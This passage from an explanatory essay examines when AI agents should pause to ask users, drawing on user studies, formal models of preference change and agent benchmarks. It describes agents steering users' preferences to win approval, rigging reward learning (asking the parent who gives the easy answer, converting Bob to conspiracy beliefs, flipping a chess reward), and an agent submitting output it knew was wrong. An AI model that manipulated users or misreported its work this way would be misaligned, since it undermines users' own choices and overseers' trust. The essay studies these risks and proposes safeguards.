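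Ten other blind or low-vision people then used three agents for nine tasks in an online shop, a calendar and a word processor:

| Average per participant | Original agent | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Time per task | 56 s | 87 s | 129 s |

All ten participants preferred Morae to Operator, although Morae took about 50% longer. Their preference can't be attributed to the pauses alone, because Morae also played a sound for each action and confirmed results, while Operator showed a remote screen as images, which a screen reader can't read. One participant wanted Morae to show how confident it was in the options it suggested, and another wanted users to be able to set how often it paused.

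Sighted people who leave an agent running have something in common with these participants, since they can't see the options it passes over either.

### What the user can judge

A good option is of little use if the owner can't tell that it is good. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), Zhu, Katt and Kaski model a user who accepts or rejects each proposed change with limited effort. The probability of acceptance is

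p = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ · [ΔV − ρ · g(d)])).

ΔV is how much the user would gain from the change, d is how far it departs from the present state, and g(d) is the burden of evaluating it, which grows with d. The parameter ρ sets how heavily that burden counts for this user, and κ sets how decisively they respond. In one of Zhu and colleagues' illustrations, the gain equals d, the burden is d², ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. The last column below gives the *Fisher information*, which measures how much a single reply can teach the agent about ρ:

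| Size of change d | Gain | Effort penalty | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

The agent learns almost nothing about ρ from proposing a small change, because the user will probably accept it. It learns most from a proposal that the user will probably reject. Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the burden eventually outgrows the gain. Their planning method, which accounts for what the agent learns from the user's responses, beat simpler methods in simulations where the effort of evaluation was the main obstacle.

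That is a reason to interpret rejections carefully, but it hardly justifies sending the owner a plan that is too long to read, because an agent that pauses once or twice in a task has few chances to use what it learns about ρ. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the owner wants discounts and sends a forty-page discount plan for approval. An owner who wants discounts would reject it half the time because it is too much to check, and an owner who doesn't want them would always reject it. After a rejection, the probability that the owner wants discounts is still (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 2/3. If the agent instead sends a one-page outline that the owner can easily judge, it learns much more from a rejection.

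The model also assumes that people reject what they can't evaluate, but users with approval fatigue may do the opposite.

The agent can also tell the user what to look at. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that learn from human demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot uses an existing method to work out which features the person taught well, which they neglected and which are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the first group, starts afresh on the neglected features and ignores the irrelevant ones. It then shows the person two movements that differ in a neglected feature and asks them to focus on that feature when comparing the two.

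In simulations with few questions, starting from these corrected beliefs improved results by up to 30.8% over the standard method. In a study with people, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each helped significantly, and each made the other more effective. But the robot's model assumes that people told to focus on one feature ignore all the others. If the web shop agent asks the owner to compare two plans on returns, and the owner picks the cheaper one out of habit, the agent will draw a false conclusion about returns. The agent can reduce this risk by keeping the plans as similar as possible in other respects.

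### A pause in the sales task

After finding the competitor and finishing the market analysis, the agent could send this message:

> Sales fell in March because a new competitor opened. It sells most of your best-selling products for about 10% less and accepts free returns for a year, while you accept them for 30 days. I found no errors in your prices or sales records. The price comparison is attached. Which response should I plan? A small advertising campaign, with prices held, would cost about €4,000, and sales would recover in six months. Offering free returns for a year would cost about €6,000, with recovery also in six months. Discounts of 15% would cost about €7,000, with recovery in three months. These recovery times are rough estimates. Would a faster recovery or longer returns be worth the extra cost? You can also change one of these options or suggest something else. I have not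 booked or sent anything, and I will wait for your answer before writing the plan.

The owner can read this in a minute or two and check the main finding against the attachment. The agent leaves out the favourite product line, which wouldn't change the plan, and the larger campaign, which wouldn't be the best choice under any likely preference. It doesn't say which option it expects the owner to choose. Some owners would want to know, as the Morae participant did, but telling them could sway their choice.

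The agent invites the owner to suggest something else because its list may be incomplete. If the owner replies, "Could we do 90 days of free returns instead?", the agent learns of a preference that none of its options covered. It can then estimate what 90 days would cost and, if the figure is close to what the owner would expect, start writing.

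## When a pause changes what the user wants

The sales agent left its own preference out of its message to avoid swaying the owner. But it also chose which options to list and stopped before working any of them out in detail, and both choices can affect what the owner ends up wanting.

Suppose the owner asks for a way to win customers back without discounts, and the agent starts designing a loyalty club. It could stop after an hour with a rough one-page draft. The owner reads it, reflects that customers mostly come for good advice, and decides to offer advice by phone instead. Or the agent could stop after two days with a working prototype that carries the shop's logo. The owner clicks through it, likes it and decides to launch the club. Either way, the owner is still happy with the decision months later. With invented numbers, the owner would rate the two plans like this:

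| When the owner rates them | Phone advice | Loyalty club |
|---|---|---|
| Before any pause | 6 | 5 |
| After the rough draft | 8 | 4 |
| After the prototype | 5 | 9 |

If the agent is scored on the owner's satisfaction after the pause, it earns 8 for stopping at the draft and 9 for stopping at the prototype. So it does better with the prototype, even though the owner preferred phone advice beforehand and would have preferred it even more after seeing the draft.

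### The steering argument

The example follows a general pattern:

1. A good pause serves what the user wants.
2. What the user wants after a pause depends on what the agent showed and when.
3. The agent chooses what to show and when.
4. The agent's score is the user's approval after the pause.
5. The agent can therefore raise its score by steering the user towards a wish that is easy to satisfy, even if another pause would have served the user better.

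Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it doesn't specify *when* the user wants the thing. The date doesn't matter for the owner's 30% minimum margin, which stays the same all week, but the loyalty club case depends entirely on it.

Premise 2 is true of only some wishes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how choosing something changes how much people like it, and reports that this happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. Triggered preferences, for which the agent most needs to pause, have no history, so they are probably among the easiest to steer.

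Under Premise 3, the agent decides when to stop, but its designers or the user could make that decision instead. Premise 4 is close to common practice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats the standard way of training language models on human feedback as similar to scoring by final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it. If users rate prototypes higher than drafts, training will favour agents that stop at prototypes, even if those agents have no intention to steer the user.

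The conclusion also needs an assumption missing from the list, that some wishes are easier to satisfy than others and that the agent's choice of pause responds to the difference. If both pauses in the example led to a rating of 8, the agent would gain nothing by steering.

### Advice and new information

One objection is that every adviser influences the people they advise. An accountant has to mention one option first, and the client may come to prefer it. Kanwal and Tran accept this and call influence natural and expected. But the steering argument concerns how the agent chooses between ways of influencing the user, so it doesn't depend on influence being bad. One accountant might show a client a detailed model because it is easier to judge than a sketch. Another might show it because clients who see detailed models rarely complain. Only the second would behave differently if clients complained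 equally often whichever they saw.

Some users object even to open persuasion. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users, and many wanted it to leave the decision to them. Those opposed were a minority, so banning all advice would probably disappoint more people than it would please.

Another objection is that new information can improve a goal. An owner who learns of the competitor's returns policy and then wants to match it has a better-informed goal. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of a tutoring or therapy program. In the loyalty club example, however, the owner saw only true things at either pause. The owner learned more about the club from the prototype, while the draft left room to think about what customers value. There is more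 reason to call a new goal an improvement if the user still holds it after learning what the other pause would have brought to mind.

The owner's later endorsement can't settle the matter, because the owner endorses whichever plan they end up with. Legal scholars and philosophers have faced the same problem with *nudges*, ways of presenting a choice that make one option more likely. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. Pettigrew (2023) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that this test often seems to give the wrong answer when the nudge leads to an experience that changes the person's values. The person then approves of the nudge only because it worked. Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test has no unique answer in such cases, since people might be happy either way.

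The economist Robert Sugden doubts that these are changes of preference. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes him on a patient called Thomas, who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor nudges him. Sugden suggests that the doctor may only be directing Thomas's attention. That may also be a better description of the shop owner, who thinks about customers when reading the draft and about the club when using the prototype. But the agent gains just as much from directing the owner's attention as from changing the owner's values.

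### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small example. A child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor and will adopt whichever goal the first parent they ask recommends. Reaching the goal is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker and 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of which parent to ask first determines the goal.

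A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can shift, on average, which goal it learns. In an *uninfluenceable* process, the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control, and asking only reveals them. The owner's minimum margin is such a fact. The choice between phone advice and the loyalty club is riggable because the agent can determine the answer by choosing when to stop.

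Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents to play the child on a grid where each move lowers the score by 0.1. The mother's answer counted as correct. In one version, the agent had learned that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". It still walked to the mother and back before collecting the money, scoring 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have scored by going straight there, because it adopted the banker's goal only after she answered. In another version, both parents would say "doctor". The agent then avoided them and took the money, because until it asked, its score counted each goal as 50% likely. It scored 4.9 by that measure but −0.1 by the correct goal. A sales agent can steer in the same way by pressing ahead without asking when it expects an inconvenient answer.

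The proposed remedy is to define the goal by what the agent would have learned under some fixed default behaviour. For example, an agent told to pursue whatever goal someone writes on a note in an hour's time has an incentive to write the note itself. It loses that incentive if its goal is instead what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on.

The choice of default matters a great deal for a triggered preference. Without the agent, the owner might never have heard of the competitor, and so would have no wishes about it for the agent to follow. A more useful default would be a standard pause, such as a plain report of the finding with a rough sketch of each option. The agent would then gain nothing by choosing a different moment, provided it could predict what the owner would have said at the standard pause.

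### Eight objectives for changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues ask what an agent should maximize if its actions can change the person's preferences. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, adds the person's *cognitive state* θ to an ordinary MDP. It covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. The agent's action a can change both the state of the world s and the cognitive state, with probability

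T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The *NOPA* model of household helpers has a similar rule for how goals change. The DR-MDP also has a separate reward function R_θ for every cognitive state, and any of them can evaluate any step. The owner's reward function from before the pause can therefore evaluate what happens after it, and the one from after the pause can evaluate what happened before. If no policy is best under all these reward functions, someone has to decide which of them count.

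In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates doing nothing at 10 per step and conspiracy content at −100. As a believer, he rates doing nothing at −100 and the content at 100. Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. Over two steps, showing the content earns −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the system converts him.

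In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The AI can push him to become one, but he will then hate the life. The table shows what an agent would do in each case under eight objectives, with Bob starting in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose preferences evaluate each step | Converts Bob? | Pushes the man into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
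| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Yes | No |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | No | No |
| Myopic | The person's at that step, ignoring all later steps | No | Yes |
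| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | No | No |

*ParetoUD* is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a policy only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as doing nothing, then rules out any allowed policy that another beats. In both examples, this objective and the constrained one avoid harm by doing nothing.

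In the loyalty club example, the plans ParetoUD allows depend on how the owner rates doing nothing. If every version of the owner rates it at 3, ParetoUD allows both plans, so it doesn't stop the agent from steering towards the club. At 4.5 it allows only phone advice, because the owner who saw the draft rates the club at 4. At 6 it allows neither, because the owner who saw the prototype rates phone advice at 5 and two of the three ratings for the club are below 6. The agent then does nothing, which an owner who has asked for help probably wouldn't want.

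Planning over a shorter period helps only in some cases. Carroll and colleagues consider a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after switching to the second. They prove that if the switch would raise the person's long-run average satisfaction above any level possible without it, an agent that maximizes real-time reward will cause the switch once it plans far enough ahead. An agent that will run the shop's promotions for years therefore has more reason to reshape the owner's tastes than one that writes a single plan. But an agent that looks only one step ahead may serve clickbait, which pleases people now and loses their trust later.

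No formula based only on rewards and transitions can separate good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues show this with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she resents when tired and welcomes once energized. Her case has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. The two objectives that protect both Bob and the would-be poet also keep the trainer from nudging Diana.

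Kanwal and Tran reply that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and that designers should limit influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They compare the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy with those under a baseline policy, and cap the difference both at each step and in total. The baseline can vary with the setting. For a tutoring program, it might be a human tutor.

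This budget suits agents that are supposed to help, but it compares only average preferences, so an agent that was equally likely to push the owner towards discounts or towards advertising could show no influence. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same flaw in a chess example. A coin toss decides which colour an agent plays, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns its reward when the other side wins. Each colour is still rewarded half the time, but the agent now tries to lose, which is much easier. Kanwal and Tran also require that the person endorse the outcome at the end, a condition that both the phone service and the loyalty club would meet.

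Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can only indirectly express wishes about being influenced. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) discusses a notation that can reward events for happening in a particular order, such as a diner getting dessert only after the main course. An owner could use the same kind of rule to ask for rough alternatives before any finished design.

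### Whose goal should count

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) studies changing tastes by considering a person who plans their spending and can revise the plan later. If they give extra weight to the near future, they will abandon the plan even if nothing unexpected happens. They stick to it only if they discount the future at a constant rate.

Strotz described two strategies for people who foresee this. They can *precommit* by closing off later options, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or by attaching a penalty to them. Or they can practise *consistent planning*, choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow. Strotz thought precommitment was fairly rare because people are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep options open.

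*Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (Hammond, 1976) describes a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become addicted. Once they have tried it, they will prefer to continue. A *naive* chooser starts, intending to stop, and becomes addicted, while a *sophisticated* chooser foresees this and never starts. An owner who asks to see a prototype "just out of interest" may be in the same position. If they know that they always launch what they can click on, they should ask for a sketch instead. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* examines cases in which naive and sophisticated choice lead to the same plan.

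Foresight helps the owner carry out their present wishes, but it doesn't show that those wishes should prevail over later ones. Strotz considered a person who sets up an irrevocable trust and then tries to revoke it, and asked, "At which date should sovereignty inhere in the maker?" He compared one person at different dates to many different people, and thought the question had no neutral answer. For a user and an agent, there are four main candidate answers.

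**The owner's goal at the start** is a good source of limits, such as a minimum margin or a ban on collecting customers' data, because the agent can't have steered it yet. But it can't settle a triggered preference, and an agent that always followed it would keep the owner from learning anything. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

The owner's goal at the pause reflects what they now know about the competitor, and they can still change course easily. This is usually the best time to decide, but the agent can influence the decision by choosing when to pause.

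The owner's goal at the end is based on the most experience of the plan they chose. But by then the agent has also had the most time to shape what the owner wants, and the owner has no experience of the plan they rejected.

**The goal after full information.** Philosophers have proposed judging things as a calm, impartial and fully informed observer would. Carroll and colleagues argue that nobody can reach that state, and that no known method can reliably infer what people would want if they did from their actual, biased answers. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) objects to a related standard, a person's preferences "purified" of errors, because behavioural economists have found that people have no stable preference ranking to purify. Even an owner who saw both the draft and the prototype might choose differently depending on which came first.

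Pettigrew avoids picking a single date by combining the utilities of a person's different selves. With the ratings from the example, let w be the weight of the owner before the pause and 1 − w the weight of the owner afterwards. Stopping at the draft and offering phone advice is worth 6w + 8(1 − w), and stopping at the prototype and launching the club is worth 5w + 9(1 − w). The two are equal at w = 0.5, and the draft is better when the earlier owner has more weight than the later one. Choosing the weights therefore raises the same problem as choosing a date.

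One workable approach is to base the limits and the rules for pausing on the user's starting goal, and to choose between the remaining options based on the user's goal at the time of the pause. The user's approval at the end can then show whether the agent carried out the decision well, but it is poor evidence that the agent paused at the right time.

### Settling for finished work

An owner can choose a finished prototype over an option they value more, even if their taste never changes. Suppose the owner consistently values phone advice at 8 and the club at 7, and preparing either one subtracts 3. At the draft stage, phone advice is worth 5 and the club 4. Once the agent has built the club, it is worth 7 because no work remains, while phone advice is still worth 5, so the owner sensibly keeps the club and is pleased to have it. Counting all the work, however, the club was worth only 4,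 so pausing after the build instead of at the draft stage reduced the value by 1. A score based on the owner's satisfaction at the pause would have risen from 5 to 7.

People also tend to stay with a project because of what they have already put into it, even when stopping would be better. Kanwal and Tran cite a review of many studies that found this *sunk-cost effect* robust across economic decisions. The effect may be weaker when an agent did the work, because the user invested money and waiting time but little effort.

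The owner's reasons for keeping the prototype aren't strong evidence either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain why. In a fifth of the trials, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected and asked them to explain it as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. One participant chose a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

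The participants had no stake in those texts. Wu summarizes earlier research on moral attitudes in which people noticed a third to a half of the swaps, and a shop owner would surely notice if the agent replaced phone advice with a club overnight. A gradual change is the more realistic danger. An owner who at first cared most about personal service may sincerely say two days later that members' prices were always the main goal.

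### Remedies

*Checkpoints that the user fixes in advance* stop the agent from picking the moment that suits it. The owner could say, "Show me your ideas before you build any of them." The agent then actually carries out Armstrong and colleagues' default behaviour, so nobody has to predict what the owner would have said. A rule tied to the work is better than one tied to the clock, because an agent that must report at noon can still rush to have a prototype ready by then. The checkpoint isn't neutral, because stopping at the draft leads the owner towards phone advice, but at least the agent didn't choose it to improve its score.

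The drawback is that the owner has to set the rule before knowing what the agent will find. The agent should therefore treat the planned checkpoints as a minimum and be free to pause earlier if it finds something unexpected. The owner may also want to drop the rule halfway through. Shefrin (2025) describes people who make plans for various contingencies and then change their minds as events unfold. If the owner asks to skip the sketches and see a prototype, the agent should remind them of the rule and then do as they ask, unless they had specifically asked to be held to it.

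*Showing rejected alternatives* counters the advantage a plan has when it is the only one shown. It works best if all the plans are equally finished. A polished club is hard to compare with a one-line mention of phone advice, and building a second prototype might take another two days, so the agent should usually show sketches of both. The agent could also make its preferred plan look good by listing only weak alternatives. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they commit to a choice. If the owner writes down on the first morning what a good response must achieve, the agent can quote those criteria at the pause and include the rejected plan that best meets them. The owner can still revise the criteria, but will notice the change.

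*Separating who chooses the pause from who benefits* targets both premises 3 and 4. One program does the work, and another decides when to stop and what to show but gains nothing from the owner's later approval. Kanwal and Tran's model makes a similar distinction. The agent's policy chooses its actions, while designers and institutions set the *interaction structure*, meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. Kanwal and Tran offer this as a sketch and report no experiments.

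The separation is easy to undermine. The program that chooses when to pause can show the owner only what the working program has produced and reported, so if the working program never mentions phone advice, the owner's choice has already been narrowed. If the company trains both programs on customer satisfaction, it restores the incentive it meant to remove. A strict version would let the pausing program inspect the work at any time and would judge that program by rules the owner agreed to at the start, such as a requirement that the owner see the main alternatives before the working program builds one of them.

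## How to test whether an agent pauses well

To apply rules for pausing, an agent must notice that a decision belongs to the user, stop at the right step, and act correctly on the answer. A sales agent that finds the new competitor and goes straight on to a discount plan has failed to notice. If it asks about discounts only after emailing the codes, it has stopped too late. If the owner replies "hold prices" but the finished plan still has a 10% discount on page 30, the agent has failed to act on the answer.

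A success rate can't separate these failures. It can't tell judgment from luck either, since an agent that never asks will still satisfy every owner who happens to want what it guessed. Running the same tasks under several conditions tells a tester more. The success rates here are invented:

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| The agent has full instructions from the start | 90% |
| The missing information arrives at the right step, unasked | 80% |
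| The agent decides whether and when to ask | 45% |
| The agent has nobody to ask | 10% |

The drop from 90% to 80% comes from the agent having to take in an answer midway, and the drop from 80% to 45% comes from not asking, asking badly or asking at the wrong time. Gulati and colleagues supplied information at set steps in their study of late answers, but most tests of asking skip that condition and record the agent's questions instead.

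### Noticing that a decision belongs to the user

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 complete tasks and put gaps in them. Half are software repairs, and half are questions that the agent answers by writing an SQL database query. Each task has three to five *blockers*, gaps that prevent a correct solution. In 42% of the blockers information is missing, in 36% the request is ambiguous, and in 22% it contradicts itself. One task, for example, is to count the "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick".

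The agent can't find or guess the answers to a task's blockers. The researchers kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers. During the test, the agent can send questions to a program that stands in for a human. If a question targets a blocker, the program returns the answer. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question".

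Most blockers appear only during the work. The researchers checked this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without the tools for inspecting and querying the database. It could still ask questions, but it found only 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it had the tools. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would do badly on these tasks.

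Trinh and colleagues score questions by precision (the share that target a blocker) and recall (the share of blockers the agent asks about). *Ask-F1* combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The result is low if either share is low. Here are three agents facing five blockers, the last of which is the researchers' own example:

| Agent | Questions | Blockers found | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
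|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks once | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| Asks selectively | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Asks constantly | 50 | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |

The next table shows the first results. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it may ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
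| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software repair** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
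| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

A rough calculation suggests that missed blockers explain most of the drop. The database tasks have four blockers on average. If Claude found each one independently with probability 0.61, it would find all four in 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts on 36% of tasks, which is close to the 39.3% it solved. With 90% recall, an agent would find all four blockers in 66% of attempts, up from 14%.

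Agents don't always act on problems they recognize. On the database tasks where Claude could ask questions, a language model classified 20 of Claude's failures as pursuing the wrong objective or making up information. In 8 of the 20, Claude had clear evidence that its output was wrong but submitted it anyway.

Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' online leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. GPT 6 Astra had 65.3. These figures are unlabeled but are probably percentages of tasks solved, because GPT 5.3 Codex's 4.3 is close to the 4% it solved in the paper and far from its Ask-F1 of 28%. Comparisons with the paper are risky, since the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 24% there and 38.3 on the leaderboard. Two thirds of the tasks are also public, so some newer models may have seen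 them in training. Even so, some leading models now solve most of these tasks.

### What Ask-F1 leaves out

Ask-F1 does not account for when an agent asks a question. An agent that asks about discounts before writing the sales plan gets the same score as one that asks after writing forty pages.

It also gives every blocker the same weight. Suppose the sales task has two blockers: the report's file format and whether to sign an advertising contract the shop can't cancel. An agent that asks only about the format scores 67%, and so does one that asks only about the contract. This matters less in HiL-Bench itself, where every blocker is supposed to be serious enough to spoil the task.

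The score implies an odd rule for when to ask. Let k be the number of blockers, n the number of questions so far and h the number of blockers found. If every relevant question finds a different blocker, Ask-F1 equals 2h/(n + k). One more question, with probability p of finding a new blocker, then raises the expected score if

p > h/(n + k),

which is half the current score. An agent with a score of 80% should ask only if p is above 40%, while an agent with 20% should ask whenever p is above 10%. But if finding a blocker is worth 10 and a question subtracts 1, the right threshold is 10% for both. The difference matters beyond testing, because Trinh and colleagues also base a reward for training agents on Ask-F1.

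The stand-in for the human matches each message to at most one blocker, so an agent that asks two linked questions in one message gets only one answer, although a real user might prefer a single message.

Finally, every blocker has one correct answer, fixed before the agent starts. The agent has to work to discover the gap, but nothing it discovers changes the answer. If the agent reported a surprising finding and asked "Does this change what you want?", the program would probably reply "irrelevant question", since it rejects questions that are too broad.

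### Gaps that don't matter

Every HiL-Bench task contains something the agent needs to ask about, so the test can't show whether an agent leaves the user alone when it should. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) included tasks with gaps that agents can fill themselves. They removed details from existing tasks and ran agents several times on each incomplete version. They labelled a version *outcome-critical* if the agent always failed, *divergent* if the results varied, and *benign* if it always succeeded. The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign versions. Gulati and colleagues took their 84 task variants from this set.

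Sorting tasks by what happens when agents try them is more reliable than asking a language model which gaps look serious. But the labels depend on which agents were tested, and a stronger agent may be able to fill a gap that stopped a weaker one.

On the tasks with software tools, GPT-5.2 asked something in 97% of its runs, and the option to ask raised its success rate by 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained just as much with fewer than half as many questions. Pu and colleagues also told Claude different things about how busy the user was:

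| Note in the agent's instructions | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in average progress on the task |
|---|---|---|
| The user is waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| The user is working but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| The user is very busy | 124 | 16.7 points |

Claude took the notes into account. It asked the most questions (0.99 per run) on outcome-critical tasks when the user was waiting, and the fewest (0.22 per run) on benign tasks when the user was busy.

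Pu and colleagues measure efficiency by the average gain per question. That average is about 0.13 points both with no note and with a busy user, so it doesn't show which agent asked better. The extra 62 questions without the note raised progress by 6.6 points, or 0.11 each. The next 80 questions, up to the total for a waiting user, added only 2.3 points, or 0.03 each. If the user's time for one question is worth 0.05 points of progress, the agent with no note does best, with a net gain of 14 points, compared with 12.3 with a waiting user and 10.5 with a busy user. Pu and colleagues leave estimating the value of the user's time to future work.

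### Goals the agent can't carry out as stated

*AppWorld-UL*, the test by Chen and colleagues with the out-of-stock shirt, covers requests that are incomplete, impossible, or in need of the user's confirmation. It has 516 tasks in nine simulated apps. In one impossible task, the user asks the agent to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist, and can supply the right one when told. In one confirmation task, the user's brother has sent money for some shopping, but the amount doesn't match the price of the items on his list. When the agent points this out, the user checks with the brother, who had forgotten to mention a paper shredder.

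The shredder case is close to the owner's situation, because the agent's finding leads the user to want something new. But the answer is fixed in advance. In at least some confirmation tasks, the user has also already said when to check back, so those tasks test whether the agent remembers a standing instruction. That is easier than recognizing without being told that the user should make a decision.

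An agent passes only if it completes the task and asks every required question. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, passed 61.8% of impossible tasks, 60.8% of confirmation tasks and 50.0% of incomplete ones. It passed 35.7% of tasks that combined two or three of these problems. GPT-5.5 passed 41.8% of all tasks. It completed 78.1% of tasks when it had all the user's answers from the start, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer anything.

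In AppWorld-UL, Chen and colleagues deliberately don't penalize extra questions, because an agent may have a good question that they didn't think of. But this lets an agent ask about everything without losing points. HiL-Bench does penalize extra questions, so an agent loses points even when its unexpected question is sensible. Subtracting the pause cost for each question would avoid both problems, since an agent would lose only the value of the user's time for a sensible extra question.

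### Stopping at the right step

None of these three tests scores the timing of a question. One way to score it is to mark in advance the step where the agent should pause, as in the tests of the web agent Morae. This method is strict, because a pause one step early counts as a mistake even if it does no harm.

Another way is to have a language model judge each run. Pu and colleagues tried this and found problems with timing or strategy in at most 4% of the runs with questions. But Gulati and colleagues concluded that models ask about the goal too late. The judge may have missed late questions because a question can look reasonable in the transcript even if an earlier answer would have saved hours of work.

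A tester can measure that loss by running the task again and supplying the same answer at the best step. Suppose an agent asks about discounts 60% of the way through the task and succeeds in 50% of runs. If it succeeds in 75% of runs when the tester supplies the answer just after it finds the competitor, asking late reduced its success rate by 25 percentage points. This comparison takes many runs, but it measures the harm caused by asking late rather than how far from a marked step the agent asked.

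### Acting on the answer

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested whether models can follow a user whose request changes. They turned tasks that normally consist of one request into conversations with up to seven user messages. After the first message, the user makes six changes: two *reveal* a new detail, two *revise* an earlier one, and two *switch* to a related task, such as booking a table after finding a restaurant.

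The researchers wrote each conversation backwards from the original task. By the last message, the user wants exactly what the original request asked for, so the existing answer key still works. These are the percentages of correct results for five of the nine models, with the single request first and the changing conversation second:

| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Coding |
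|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 / 80.5 | 80 / 71 | 65 / 57 | 86 / 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 / 82.0 | 75 / 72 | 51 / 40 | 86 / 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 / 78.5 | 76 / 53 | 36 / 15 | 76 / 76 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 / 79.5 | 75 / 68 | 55 / 52 | 86 / 72 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 / 82.0 | 72 / 66 | 49 / 34 | 72 / 0 |

All nine models lost at least 16 points in mathematics, although the problems are at grade-school level. In coding, some lost little or nothing. There were only 50 coding tasks, so GPT 5.5's drop amounts to three tasks. GPT 5.1 used up its limit of 100 tool calls per message, so its score of 0 is weak evidence of how well it follows a changed request. DeepSeek and Kimi K2.6 had a limit of 200, so their coding scores are hard to compare with the other models' scores.

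Switching tasks lowered scores the most. In mathematics conversations with two changes, GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% when both were reveals, 97.0% when both were revisions, and 87.5% when both were switches. These conversations were equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference.

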